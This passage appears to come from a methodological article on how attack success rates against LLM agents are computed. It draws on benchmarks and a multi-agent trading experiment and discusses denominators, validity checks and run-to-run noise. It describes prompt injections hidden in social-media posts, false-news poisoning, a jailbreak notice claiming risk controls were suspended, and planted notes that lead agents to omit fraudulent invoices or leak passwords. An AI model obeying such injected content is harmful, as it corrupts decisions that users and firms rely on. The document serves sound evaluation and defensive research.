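A definition with no clean run (a run without the attack) can also overstate an attack's success, by counting mistakes the agent would have made anyway. In one case that Jin and colleagues describe, a planted note explains away several suspicious invoices, and the attack succeeds if the agent's fraud report omits at least one of them. An agent could omit an invoice by mistake, so a clean run would be needed to isolate the note's effect. Ordinary failures are common in this benchmark. On a subset of 60 cases, one agent fully completed only 50% of the tasks without an attack. In many of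 the benchmark's cases, though, the unsafe behaviour can't occur without the attack. For example, one attack tries to make the agent copy a planted password into a web page, and without the attack there is no such password to copy.

### Eligibility in *JevAdvBench*

The definition in *JevAdvBench* sets more conditions than the others in the table. The benchmark contains 862 questions and twelve attack methods, most of which edit the material the model must judge. Some misspell or reword it, others add background, a third party's opinion or an invalid argument, and others insert a command. A few reorder or add answer options.

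Each question first needs a reference answer. People reviewed or settled 185 of these answers, three language-model agents working independently of the reference agreed on 41, and a program computed 50. The remaining 586 are answers that Jev itself gave consistently over ten runs.

The clean decision must then match the reference. For a yes-or-no question, the model's probability must fall on the correct side of one half. For a choice between options, the model must pick the correct one. For a rating, its expected level must be within half a level of the reference. A few questions have a range of acceptable answers instead.

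The researchers sent each clean question to Jev twice before building any attack, and excluded questions that failed either time from Jev's ASR. They then searched for an edit that would change the answer, and afterwards sent the clean and edited versions three times each. A question stayed eligible if at least two answers to the clean version were right, and the attack succeeded if at least two answers to the edited version were wrong.

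The edit must also leave the right answer unchanged. If someone adds "the customer has now received a refund" to a support ticket, a model may be right to change its decision. *JevAdvBench* used language models to check for this. One model judged, by majority vote, every edit that could have changed the answer. Every edit that fooled any of the tested models then went through a stricter check, and the reviewers discarded it only if a model from another provider agreed that the answer had changed.

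Of 7,802 edited questions, 5,586 passed the review. Reordering the options can't change the right answer, so those edits all passed automatically. Only 43% of the edits that added supposedly irrelevant background passed, because the background often contained relevant facts. The review made the biggest difference for attacks that add wrong options closely resembling the right one. Many of the new options restated the correct answer, and only 67 of the 357 edits passed. The review lowered this method's ASR from 38.4% to 8.3%.

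The attacks flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions across all eligible question-method pairs, while 0.17% of the clean calls in the evaluation were wrong. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.8%. A planted command to ignore the task flipped 92.0% of decisions, an invalid argument with no command flipped 77.2%, and reordering the options flipped 2.4%.

The 46.3% figure averages very different attacks, weighting each method by its number of eligible questions. Reordering the evidence flipped 72.0% of decisions but barely affects the average, because only 25 questions were eligible. Giving all twelve methods equal weight would lower the average to about 44%. An adversary who could try all twelve on each question, and needed only one to work, would flip Jev's decision on 91.5% of the questions it answers correctly.

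The benchmark also reports a drop in accuracy equal to 42.1% of clean accuracy. This is an adjusted net change, and its 4-point difference from the ASR could come from corrected mistakes or from the two figures being based on different requests.

The denominator has a much larger effect for a weaker model. Von 1.3, an open model tested with the same edits, answered 55.3% of clean questions correctly and had an ASR of 42.1%, close to Jev's. Multiplying each model's ASR by its clean accuracy gives a rough rate over all questions, about 23% for Von and 43% for Jev. On that measure, Von would look almost twice as robust, mainly because it got so many clean questions wrong.

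The reference answers are the weakest part of this design. More than two thirds of them originally came from Jev, so Jev is usually scored as correct on those questions when it repeats them, which inflates its clean accuracy. If one of those answers is wrong, an attack that pushes Jev to the right answer counts as a success. To check for wrong references, the researchers had three language-model agents answer the questions without seeing the references. The agents' answers matched 584 of the 591 references that originally came from Jev, and a review corrected five of the other seven. Few references are therefore likely to be wrong, unless the agents make the same mistakes as Jev. For the other models, clean accuracy on these questions partly measures agreement with Jev.

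### What to do with an invalid edit

*DecisionRobust* also checks whether an edit preserves the right answer, but it keeps the question in the denominator even when the edit fails the check and can't count as a success. An edit passes if two outside language models both give the reference answer to the edited question without having seen that answer.

At least one edit flipped Jev's decision on 69.7% of the inputs it had answered correctly. Counting only edits for which outside models confirmed the original answer lowered the rate to 36.6%. On NevIR, where the model has to pick the relevant passage for a query, the rate for multiple-choice questions fell from 98.0% to 20.4%. So nearly half of the apparent successes overall, and most of those on NevIR, came from edits that failed this check.

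If the denominator is fixed, a question whose edits all fail the validity check still lowers the success rate, even though the attack can never succeed on it. *JevAdvBench* removes invalid edits from both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose a tester attacks 100 questions with one edit each, 40 edits flip the decision, and 30 edits are invalid, including 20 of those that flipped it. With a fixed denominator, the success rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. With the invalid edits removed from both counts, it is 20 out of 70, or 29%.

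To address the problem, Wang and colleagues had three language models examine a sample of 400 tasks on which the attack had succeeded. On average, the models found that the right answer was unchanged in 96.75% of them. Wang and colleagues did not adjust the ASR, but if the same share holds for all successes, the average ASR of 72% should be about 70%.

A validity check should depend only on the edit. In *JevAdvBench*, the stricter stage of review covers only edits that fooled a model, because an invalid edit inflates the attack success rate (ASR) only when it succeeds. But invalid edits that fooled no model can remain in the denominator and lower the rate slightly, so the published ASR is probably slightly low in this respect.

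### Filters applied after the attack

A tester who excludes cases based on how the system behaved without an attack can list the eligible decisions before choosing an attack and use the same list for every attack on that system. If the tester instead excludes runs based on what happened under attack, the denominator of the success rate depends partly on the attack and can differ from one attack to another.

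Dropping invalid outputs can only raise the attack success rate (ASR), because an agent can't carry out the adversary's instruction without producing a usable output, so only failed attacks are removed. The same is true of dropping runs in which an agent never makes a choice. In the commercial apps that Hu and colleagues tested, agents chose a candidate in 72.4% of attacked runs, and the ASR over all attacked runs was 45.8%. Counting only the runs that ended in a choice would raise the ASR to 63%. With either filter, an attack that makes a system break down more often gets a higher score even if it flips no more decisions.

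The attack also changed how often the agents made a choice, which they did in only 42.0% of clean runs. A clean run with no choice counts as not selecting the adversary's candidate, so some of the flips may have been from no choice to the adversary's candidate. Restricting the test to runs that ended in a choice would exclude different cases from the clean runs than from the attacked ones.

Unfinished tasks are harder to handle because an attack can succeed even if the agent never finishes the user's task. Suppose the same attack runs against two agents on 100 cases each. It succeeds 40 times against each agent, and each agent finishes 50 tasks.

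| | Attack succeeds, task finished | Attack succeeds, task unfinished | Attack fails, task finished | Attack fails, task unfinished | Rate over all cases | Rate over finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 40% | 60% |
| Agent B | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 20% |

The filtered rate equals the original rate times the share of successful attacks in which the agent finished the task, divided by the share of all runs in which it did. For agent A, these shares are 75% and 50%, so filtering raises the rate by half. For agent B, they are 25% and 50%, so filtering halves the rate.

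Jin and colleagues report both rates for nine combinations of agent software and language model. The filter raised the rate for five and lowered it for four. Two of the combinations finished almost the same share of tasks but moved in opposite directions:

| Agent and model | All cases | Completed tasks | Remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 24 of 155 (15.5%) | 15 of 62 (24.2%) | 9 of 93 (9.7%) |
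| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash | 75 of 155 (48.4%) | 24 of 61 (39.3%) | 51 of 94 (54.3%) |

Part of the explanation may be what the attacks do. An attack that makes an agent leave a suspicious invoice out of a fraud report makes the report wrong, so the task tends to fail when such an attack succeeds. An attack that slips a password into a web page can leave the page working, and the agent has to produce the page for the leak to happen. Results for two kinds of attack fit this pattern. Attacks that plant misleading context succeeded in 16 of 25 cases against OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5, but in only 2 of the 7 where the agent completed the task. Attacks that corrupt or leak through the output succeeded in 15 of 27 cases against Codex with GLM-5.1, and in 9 of the 11 where it completed the task. The samples are small and the models differ, so these results illustrate the mechanism but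 don't prove it.

On the 60-case subset mentioned earlier, the attacks also reduced the share of tasks that agents fully completed, from 50.0% in the clean runs to 31.7%. To exclude tasks that are too hard for the agent, a tester could restrict the denominator to tasks it completes in the clean run, since the attack can't affect that list.

A rate over completed tasks is still useful. A user who receives a finished report has little reason to check for an attack, and may want to know how often one succeeded anyway. But a low rate doesn't mean that the agent resists attack, because attacks may have succeeded in the excluded runs, where the agent didn't complete the task.

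The same distinction applies to services that act on a model's decision only when the model is confident. *JevAdvBench* tested this with a confidence threshold of 0.8, on questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. Under attack, 58.7% of the answers still passed the threshold, and 23.5% of those were wrong. The 23.5% is the relevant error rate for someone who relies on the executed decisions. The adversary causes a wrong automatic decision in only 13.8% of attacked requests, because the service sends many requests to a person instead. A model can lower that rate by losing confidence under attack, but then people have more decisions to review.

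Testers can also filter attacks by whether they worked. *DecisionRobust* chose 141 edits from a pool of 10,093 for its final test set, favouring those that had fooled more of six selection models while trying to keep a range of tasks. A high attack success rate on one of those six models is partly a result of this selection, so the researchers also tested 24 models that had played no part in it. The rate on those 24 models measures how well attacks selected for success transfer to a new system, and it is likely to be higher than the rate for a typical edit from the pool.

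## A controlled experiment: attacks on a multi-agent trading system

In an August 2026 preprint, Na and colleagues reported the number of flips and the number of eligible days for nearly every success rate in their trading experiment. Readers can therefore recompute the rates with other denominators and see which conclusions change.

### The system and the attacks

The system imitates a trading firm. Analysts write reports on prices, company finances, news and social-media posts. Two researchers debate the reports, one arguing for buying and the other against it. A trader agent then proposes a decision, and a risk manager makes the final choice to buy, sell or hold. Each decision takes around ten calls to a language model. The trader and the risk manager run on GPT-4.1, and the analysts run on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

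Na and colleagues ran the system on Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin for the 61 trading days from January to March 2026, which makes 305 asset-days. They chose a period after the models' training data ends so that the models couldn't reproduce later prices from that data.

The experiment has two adversaries. One can only publish content on the web, while the other can tamper with the prompt of one agent inside the system. The last two columns give the conditional ASR for each target.

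| Attack | What the adversary changes | Target "sell" | Target "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (false news) | A tenth of the articles the news analyst retrieves | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Indirect prompt injection (hidden instructions) | A tenth of the social-media posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Persuasive adversary | The instructions of one researcher in the debate | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Objective hijacking (contrarian trader) | The trader's instructions | 18.0% | 13.8% |
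| Jailbreaking | The input to the risk manager | 95.5% | 98.9% |

The false news replaces an article's headline, summary and text but leaves its numerical sentiment score unchanged, so a positive story can have a negative score. The hidden instructions come after the original text of a post. The persuasive researcher is told to argue for the target regardless of the evidence. The jailbreak adds a notice to the risk manager's input, claiming that a senior executive has suspended the risk controls and telling the risk manager to choose the target by default.

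The jailbreak's success is little evidence about the risk manager role itself, because the attack combines access to a prompt, an explicit order and control of the last agent in the chain, so no later agent can correct the decision. Na and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank roles by vulnerability. In their significance tests, only one of the six comparisons among false news, hidden instructions and the contrarian trader (three for each target) showed a clear difference.

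### Which days count

Na and colleagues define their rate as

ASR = #{*i* : cleanᵢ ≠ targetᵢ and attackedᵢ = targetᵢ} / #{*i* : cleanᵢ ≠ targetᵢ},

where # means "the number of" and *i* runs over asset-days. This is the conditional ASR. The clean system bought on 122 asset-days, held on 103 and sold on 80. That leaves 305 − 122 = 183 eligible days for an adversary who wants "buy" and 305 − 80 = 225 for one who wants "sell".

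A few denominators differ from these. Na and colleagues tested the persuasive researcher twice on each day, once with each researcher speaking first, so its rate for "buy" is 195 flips in 366 attempts. One jailbreak run for Tesla is missing from the "sell" results, which leaves 214 flips in 224 attempts.

### One rate, recomputed

False news with the target "buy" flipped the decision on 35 of 183 eligible days, or 19.1%. If every "buy" under attack counted as a success, and the attack had not changed any clean "buy" decisions, the rate would be 157 of 305 days, or 51.5%. The system had already chosen "buy" on 122 of those 157 days without the attack, which accounts for 40 of the 51.5 percentage points.

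The choice of denominator also changes which target looks easier. False news flipped 49 of 225 eligible days to "sell", a conditional ASR of 21.8%, slightly higher than the 19.1% for "buy". Including the 80 days when the system chose "sell" without the attack gives an all-case target rate of 129 out of 305, or 42.3%, which makes the attack seem less effective for "sell" than for "buy" (51.5%).

For the jailbreak, the same two measures are nearly equal. It flipped 181 of 183 eligible days to "buy", so its conditional ASR is 98.9% and its all-case target rate could be as high as 99.3%. Dividing the flips by all 305 days would give only 59%.

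Na and colleagues also varied the amount of false news. The clean run and the 183 eligible days stayed the same, so any difference must come from the attacked runs. The attack flipped the decision on 35 days when 10% of the articles were false, on 52 days when 40% were false, and on 56 days when 80% were false. Eight times as much false news produced only 1.6 times as many flips. On Microsoft, which had 22 eligible days, flips rose from 12 to 13 and then fell to 8.

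### A target that changes from day to day

The target has a subscript in the formula because it can change from day to day. The contrarian trader attack reverses decisions instead of pushing them in one direction, so Na and colleagues set each day's target to the inverse of the clean decision.

This rule excludes the 103 clean holds and leaves 80 days for "buy" and 122 for "sell". The contrarian trader flipped 11 of the 80 and 22 of the 122, for a total of 33 out of 202, or 16.3%.

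The attack could still have changed the system's behaviour on the excluded days. The trader has instructions to act when the analysis suggests holding, but they don't specify a direction. If it turned a "hold" into a "buy", neither rate would count the change. The contrarian trader's 13.8% and the 19.1% for false news also cover different sets of days, since more than half of the days in the second rate are clean holds.

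Some single-asset denominators are tiny. The clean system sold Microsoft on only three days, and the contrarian trader flipped all three to "buy", a success rate of 100%. It flipped none of the four eligible days for Nvidia. The clean system never bought Tesla, so Tesla's success rate for the target "sell" is undefined.

Alongside the pooled rates, Na and colleagues report an average that gives every asset the same weight. For this attack it is 25.4%, the mean of nine rates, one for each pair of asset and target except the missing one for Tesla. Without the 100% rate from those three Microsoft days, the average would be 16.1%.

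The clean and attacked decisions are both the risk manager's, so the attack's low success rate doesn't show that the trader ignored its new instructions. Na and colleagues suggest that an intact risk manager may have rejected many of the trader's proposals, although they did not test this.

### Two models with different baselines

In a second experiment, Na and colleagues compared several ways of connecting the agents, and ran each one with GPT-4.1 and with Qwen3. In the centralized design, three analysts report on prices, news and social media to a single agent, which weighs the reports and decides. False news with the target "buy" gave these results:

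| | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset-days with a valid clean decision | 304 | 297 |
| Clean "buy" | 55 | 254 |
| Eligible days | 250 | 45 |
| Flips | 59 | 30 |
| Conditional ASR | 23.6% | 66.7% |
| Flips as a share of valid days | 19% | 10% |

The published counts of clean decisions and eligible days disagree by a day or two, and some of the other Qwen3 rates do not correspond to a whole number of flips out of 45. The denominators probably varied slightly between attacks. These discrepancies are too small to affect the comparison.

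Qwen3 is almost three times as vulnerable as GPT-4.1 by the conditional ASR, but about half as vulnerable by flips as a share of all valid days. Even if the attack had flipped all 45 of Qwen3's eligible days, that would be only 15% of its valid days, still less than GPT-4.1's 19%.

Qwen3 had a higher conditional ASR than GPT-4.1 on each of the five assets, so pooling the assets doesn't explain the difference. The rates ranged from 13% to 40% for GPT-4.1 and from 50% to 79% for Qwen3, though some of the Qwen3 rates are based on only a few days.

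Because Qwen3's denominators are small and uneven, Na and colleagues also report the unconditional change in the target rate, which is the net change over a common set of asset-days. This measure confirms that GPT-4.1 is highly vulnerable in the centralized design, while the results for Qwen3 depend more on the target.

The net change still has a different maximum for each model. GPT-4.1 bought on 18% of clean days, so its rate could rise by up to 82 percentage points, while Qwen3's could rise by only about 15. Na and colleagues say that absolute success rates are not directly comparable between the two models, and instead compare how the designs rank within each model.

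The earlier bell-curve example, in which an attack raises every day's score by the same amount, gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap the baseline alone could produce. To flip 23.6% of GPT-4.1's eligible days, the attack must raise the scores by about 0.6 standard deviations. The same increase in a system that already buys on 85% of days would flip about 65% of the rest, very close to the 66.7% observed for Qwen3. Fitting the other two attacks to GPT-4.1 in the same way predicts that, on Qwen3, hidden instructions would flip about 78% of eligible days (86.0% observed) and a contrarian market analyst about 95% (93.9% observed).

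So Qwen3's high rates for "buy" may not mean that it is more susceptible to attack. But the same calculation fails for "sell". It predicts that the three attacks should flip roughly 2%, 10% and 35% of Qwen3's eligible days, whereas they flipped 16.7%, 7.6% and 11.5%. False news was much more effective against Qwen3 than its baseline predicts, and the contrarian analyst was much less effective.

The rates for "sell" also have similar denominators, with 270 eligible days for GPT-4.1 and 282 for Qwen3. On those days, GPT-4.1 was less vulnerable than Qwen3 to false news (5.6%) but more vulnerable to hidden instructions (21.0%) and to the contrarian analyst (55.7%). Neither model was more robust in general.

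### Whether the remaining days are harder to flip

In the first experiment, the false news, hidden instructions and contrarian trader attacks all did slightly worse for "buy" than for "sell". Na and colleagues' explanation is that a system inclined to buy has stronger conviction when it decides not to. The persuasive researcher attack did 11.4 points better for "buy", which they attribute to arguments for buying agreeing with the system's existing optimism.

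The first three differences, of 2.7, 5.8 and 4.2 points, are small enough to be chance. Their standard errors are roughly 4, 4 and 5 points if each asset-day is treated as independent. The persuasive researcher's difference is the clearest of the four, at about 2.3 standard errors, and it runs against the main explanation.

The results for single assets also fit that explanation badly:

| Asset | Clean buy / hold / sell | False news, "buy" | False news, "sell" | Hidden instructions, "buy" | Hidden instructions, "sell" |
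|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 39 / 19 / 3 | 12 of 22 (54.5%) | 6 of 58 (10.3%) | 12 of 22 (54.5%) | 6 of 58 (10.3%) |
| Nvidia | 36 / 21 / 4 | 10 of 25 (40.0%) | 8 of 57 (14.0%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 4 of 57 (7.0%) |
| Apple | 31 / 24 / 6 | 3 of 30 (10.0%) | 14 of 55 (25.5%) | 6 of 30 (20.0%) | 24 of 55 (43.6%) |
| Bitcoin | 16 / 23 / 22 | 7 of 45 (15.6%) | 12 of 39 (30.8%) | 11 of 45 (24.4%) | 21 of 39 (53.8%) |
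| Tesla | 0 / 16 / 45 | 3 of 61 (4.9%) | 9 of 16 (56.2%) | 0 of 61 (0.0%) | 12 of 16 (75.0%) |

Attacks towards "buy" did far better on Microsoft, which the clean system bought most often, than on Tesla, which it never bought. Success should have been lowest on Microsoft if a strong leaning left only days when the decision was hard to flip. On every asset except Apple, both attacks worked better in the direction the system already leaned. The persuasive researcher follows the same pattern for "buy", with success rising from 40.2% on Tesla to 70.5% on Microsoft, so its results may not need a separate explanation.

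Tesla also accounts for the pooled result. It supplies a third of the eligible days for "buy" but only 16 of the 225 for "sell", and the attacks almost never succeeded on its eligible days for "buy". Without Tesla, false news succeeds on 26.2% of eligible days for "buy" and 19.1% for "sell", hidden instructions on 36.1% and 26.3%, and the contrarian trader on 25.7% and 18.0%. All three differences between "buy" and "sell" change sign, even though the clean system's preference for buying is stronger over the four remaining assets.

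This is what the bell-curve example predicts. Comparing five assets can't confirm that explanation, though, because they differ in more than the system's leaning. For example, Tesla's news that quarter might have been so bad that no planted story could outweigh it.

By Na and colleagues' own definition, all 61 Tesla days were attackable. Hidden instructions flipped none of them, even when 40% of the posts contained instructions, and only two when 80% did. This definition contradicts another reason Na and colleagues give for the Tesla results, which is that an instruction to buy rarely had "an attackable day to flip" because the clean system nearly always sold or held.

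The mix of holds and opposite decisions among the eligible days may also affect the results. The 183 days for the target "buy" include 103 holds and 80 sells, while the 225 days for "sell" include 103 holds and 122 buys. If holds are easier to flip, the "buy" target has an advantage. Na and colleagues don't report separate rates for holds.

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested a single trading agent and found that a fake panel of market indicators succeeded 91% of the time when the agent was about to hold, but 12% of the time when it was about to buy. Their definition of success may explain part of this gap. They count any change from the clean decision as a success, including a change in the number of shares, and they exclude no cases. If the fake panel favoured buying, attacks on an agent already about to buy would usually count as failures.

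### Flips and money

Na and colleagues also measured how much money the flips cost. They simulated a portfolio that starts with $100,000 and can hold one asset or stay in cash. A "buy" invests everything at the day's closing price, a "sell" returns the portfolio to cash, and a "hold" changes nothing. For each successful attack, they replaced only that day's decision in the clean sequence with the attacked one, then compared the portfolio's final value with its final value under the clean sequence.

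The jailbreak flipped 97.2% of eligible decisions, averaged over the two targets, but its median effect on the portfolio was zero dollars. The simulation's rules help explain this. If the system bought Microsoft on Monday and would have held on Tuesday, an attack that makes it "buy" on Tuesday has no effect, because the money is already invested. The clean system bought Microsoft on 39 days and sold it on three, so the portfolio must already have held the stock when many of the flips to "buy" occurred. The clean system never bought Tesla, so every flip to "sell" Tesla had no effect on the portfolio.

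The jailbreak cost the portfolio an average of $43 per attempt. The contrarian trader flipped far fewer decisions and gained the portfolio an average of $40 per attempt, although the median successful flip lost $85. A few large gains outweighed many smaller losses. The averages count failed attempts as zero, while the median covers only successful flips. About one attempt in six succeeded, so a gain of $40 per attempt is roughly $250 per success.

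Each of these figures is also an average over the two targets. In a falling market, flips to "buy" tend to lose money and flips to "sell" tend to save it. An average loss of $43 per attempt could, for example, combine a loss of $200 for one target with a gain of $114 for the other. An adversary who wants to do damage would choose the target that causes the loss, so the average could understate the harm.

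When an attack continues for the whole quarter, a design with more flipped decisions can also lose less money. In the second experiment, hidden instructions with the target "buy" flipped 33.2% of eligible days in GPT-4.1's centralized design and lowered its return by 1.45 percentage points. In a hybrid design, where the analysts revise their reports after reading each other's, the instructions flipped 28.1% of eligible days but lowered the return by 6.46 points. One early purchase can keep the portfolio invested through a long fall and so reduce the return more than ten later purchases, which may have no effect.

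Other experiments have also found that attacks can change an agent's decisions without greatly changing its returns. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) describes a program that writes financial misinformation and refines it using the trading agent's responses. On Bitcoin data, it changed 26.67% of the agent's clean decisions but reduced the cumulative return only from 23.50% to 22.27%. In *TradeTrap* (2025), coordinated fake news drove an agent's decisions, but its returns stayed stable. The paper attributes this stability to constraints in the agent's design, not to resistance to misinformation.

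These returns don't measure what the adversary earns. Wang and Saxena argue that any changed decision benefits an adversary who trades ahead of it, for example by betting on a price fall before planting bad news. That adversary can profit even if the victim's portfolio is no worse off. But the adversary has no order to trade ahead of if the attacked decision leads to no trade, as with a "buy" when the money is already invested.

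### Limits of the experiment

Na and colleagues tested the five roles only with GPT-4.1 because of the cost. Other models can respond very differently to the same falsehood. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gave three newer models a position of 300 shares and a false tweet about the drug maker Eli Lilly. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 97% of its decisions, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 25% and GPT-5.6 Luna in none. When given a false press release, all three sold every time.

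All five assets are widely covered in the news. A planted article about a little-known company would have less genuine news to compete with, so the attacks might work better on such companies. Wang and Saxena found that success rates across their 15 stocks ranged from 34% to 87%, and that the choice of stock mattered more than the type of manipulation. The simulated portfolio also ignores trading costs and the difference between the closing price and the price a real order would get. These omissions matter most for attacks that cause frequent trades.

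The 305 asset-days are also not independent, because consecutive days share much of the same news. Na and colleagues allowed for this when estimating uncertainty in the financial results, by resampling ten-day blocks, but their significance tests between attacks treat each day as independent. Those tests therefore probably overstate how certain the differences are. Some flips might also have happened without an attack, a possibility that Na and colleagues examined by repeating runs.

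## Repeated runs: decisions that change without an attack

A trading system that sometimes buys and sometimes holds on the same day's data can hold in the clean run and buy in the attacked run even if the false story had no effect. A tester with only one clean run can't tell this apart from a successful attack.

### Why identical inputs give different decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model should always take the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) notes that in practice this varies across platforms.

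*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) gives the usual explanation for why outputs differ between repeated runs. Hardware calculates with limited precision, so intermediate values can vary slightly, and a slight difference can change which token has the highest probability. Every later token depends on that one, so the outputs drift further apart over a long answer or conversation. The system that Na and colleagues tested makes around ten model calls per decision, which gives small differences many chances to spread. Some models don't let the user set the temperature at all, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) names GPT-5 as one.

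The same paper shows that a steady total can hide changes in individual cases. GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements in three identical runs, and its success rate was close to 96% each time. But the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the requirements.

### The score of an attack that does nothing

Suppose an attack is inert, meaning that it has no effect on the system. Case *i* gives the target with probability *q*ᵢ in any run, attacked or not, and the runs are independent. The case is eligible with probability 1 − *q*ᵢ, and it is eligible and then "flips" with probability *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ). Over all cases,

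expected conditional ASR ≈ Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) / Σ (1 − *q*ᵢ).

(The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio isn't exactly the ratio of the averages.)

Suppose that 50 of 100 cases never give the target and the other 50 give it 30% of the time. On average, 50 + 35 = 85 cases are eligible. Of the 35 eligible cases that are unstable, 30% give the target in the attacked run, so the expected number of flips is 10.5 and the conditional ASR is 12.4%. The expected number of losses is also 10.5, because a case is as likely to leave the target between two identical runs as to reach it, so the expected net change is zero.

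The noise floor is the rate at which decisions change between identical runs without an attack. In this example it is 21%, counting changes in both directions, so it isn't directly comparable to a conditional ASR of 12.4%.

The inert score also can't exceed the baseline target rate. If *b* is that rate and *V* is the variance of *q*ᵢ across cases, the score is *b* − *V*/(1 − *b*). With a baseline of 40%, an inert attack scores zero if the system always buys on the same 40 days out of 100, and 40% if it has a 40% chance of buying every day. When the baseline is close to zero, as for an agent that would never unlock a door unprompted, noise towards the target hardly matters.

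Statisticians call this kind of effect regression to the mean. Psychologists encounter it when they study unconscious perception by selecting people who seem unaware of a stimulus and checking whether they respond to it anyway. *Regressive research* considers an awareness test no better than a coin toss. The "unaware" group would then perform well only because it included people who were aware. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* describes the same problem with single trials, some of which fall into the lowest visibility category only because of noise and look more moderate when repeated. Likewise, a single clean run puts some days on the eligible list even though the system usually buys on them.

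A real attack changes each probability from *q*ᵢ to some *r*ᵢ. Subtracting the inert score from its conditional ASR leaves

Σ (1 − *q*ᵢ)(*r*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) / Σ (1 − *q*ᵢ),

which is the average rise in the probability of the target, with more weight on cases that seldom start there. If an attack raises the 50 unstable cases from 30% to 60% and leaves the others alone, its conditional ASR is 21 out of 85, or 24.7%. Half of that is noise.

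### How often decisions change

*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, accidentally includes a change that should not affect the agent's first attempt. One version of its test adds a simulated user who gives feedback only after that attempt has failed. The temperature was also zero throughout, so first attempts should be identical with and without the user. Even so, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between passing and failing, as did 104 of 820 (12.7%) with a second model.

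A tester who mistook the simulated user for an attack would have reported successes. Suppose that half of the 113 changes went from pass to fail and that 30% of the tasks passed in the clean run (both figures are invented). The tester would then have reported that the attack broke about 56 of 294 passing tasks, or 19%.

Noise also differs between models. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs of each of 14 models on 294 questions and found that 5.37% of results changed. The number of changed results per model ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 (11%) for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The paper adds that two runs give only one estimate of the noise floor, and that this estimate would differ if the runs were repeated.

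Typed decision models seem much steadier. In *JevAdvBench*, Jev's noise floor was 0.17% (4 wrong answers in 2,388 clean calls), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07% to 0.43%. The eight open models had noise floors between zero and 0.27%. Jev's floor is negligible beside its ASR of 46.3%, but the benchmark's eligibility checks and reference answers favour questions that Jev answers consistently, so its answers could change more often on arbitrary inputs.

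*JevAdvBench* calls this floor conservative because one wrong answer in three isn't enough to count as a success. If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, two of the three answers to a question would be wrong about once in 120,000 questions. But if the errors keep falling on the same few questions, taking a majority removes far fewer of them.

The repeated calls in *Decision Hijacking* show that a model's choices of the adversary's action can be concentrated in a few cases. The paper gave Jev 510 cases, with five calls per case in each condition. In one condition, the material Jev read contained the adversary's plain request, without added markers of urgency or authority. Jev chose the adversary's action in 51 of the 2,550 calls (2.0%). Because these runs were attacked, the 51 calls are not a noise floor. In 11 cases (2.2%), Jev chose the adversary's action in a majority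 of the five calls, so those cases account for at least 33 of the 51 choices. If every case had had the same 2% chance on each call, a majority would be expected in only about 0.04 cases. Across three separate rounds of the same attack, the number of calls that chose the adversary's action was the same in 506 of the 510 cases.

Adversaries can also vary from run to run. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), a language model plays the adversary and improvises its side of the conversation. Over three runs of the same setup, the standard deviation of the ASR ranged from 0 to 11.5 points and averaged 7.1. The published figures are consistent with groups of only ten and six cases, where one changed outcome moves the rate by 10 or 17 points. *S1-Evo* (2026), which attacks typed decision models, reports an average standard deviation of 1.1 points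 over three runs and a maximum of 2.5.

### Repeating the trading experiment

Na and colleagues repeated 31 of their GPT-4.1 attack conditions three times each, at temperature zero, on 50 asset-days. They chose ten dates by a fixed rule based only on clean behaviour, so the sample would include days when the system mostly bought, mostly sold or did some of each. They kept the eligible days from the original clean run, between 27 and 50 for each condition, so one day changes a condition's rate by 2 to 3.7 percentage points.

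Repetitions of the same condition agreed fairly well, differing by 4.2 points on average, and 90% of pairs differed by at most 11 points. The pooled standard deviation was about 4.5 points, excluding one condition with a success rate near 100%. It was 6.9 points for the attacks on different roles and 3.6 for the comparison of designs. The jailbreak had the highest success rate among the role attacks in every repetition. Na and colleagues conclude that their main contrasts are much larger than this variation, and that readers should treat differences of a few points as indicative only.

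The 6.9-point variation for the role attacks is large, close to the standard deviation of 7.3 points expected if each of 35 eligible days independently had the same 25% chance of flipping. The attacks may therefore be flipping different days each time, although a handful of conditions with three repetitions each are too few to establish this. Some of the variation comes from the attacks themselves, because the program chose again in each run which articles or posts to tamper with.

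Noise may also explain why the success rate for "buy" did not rise steadily with the share of posts containing hidden instructions. The rate fell from 24.0% to 19.1% when the share rose from 10% to 40%, then rose to 26.8% at 80%. Scaled to the 183 eligible days, the role attacks' standard deviation would be about 3 points for one rate and about 4 for the difference between two, so a 4.9-point drop from noise alone would not be unusual.

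All 31 conditions were attacks, so the test measures how much the attacked runs vary, not how often the clean decisions change. Agreement between repetitions doesn't rule out a high score for an inert attack. In the 100-case example, an inert attack on a fixed list of 85 eligible cases would score about 12% each time, give or take 3 points.

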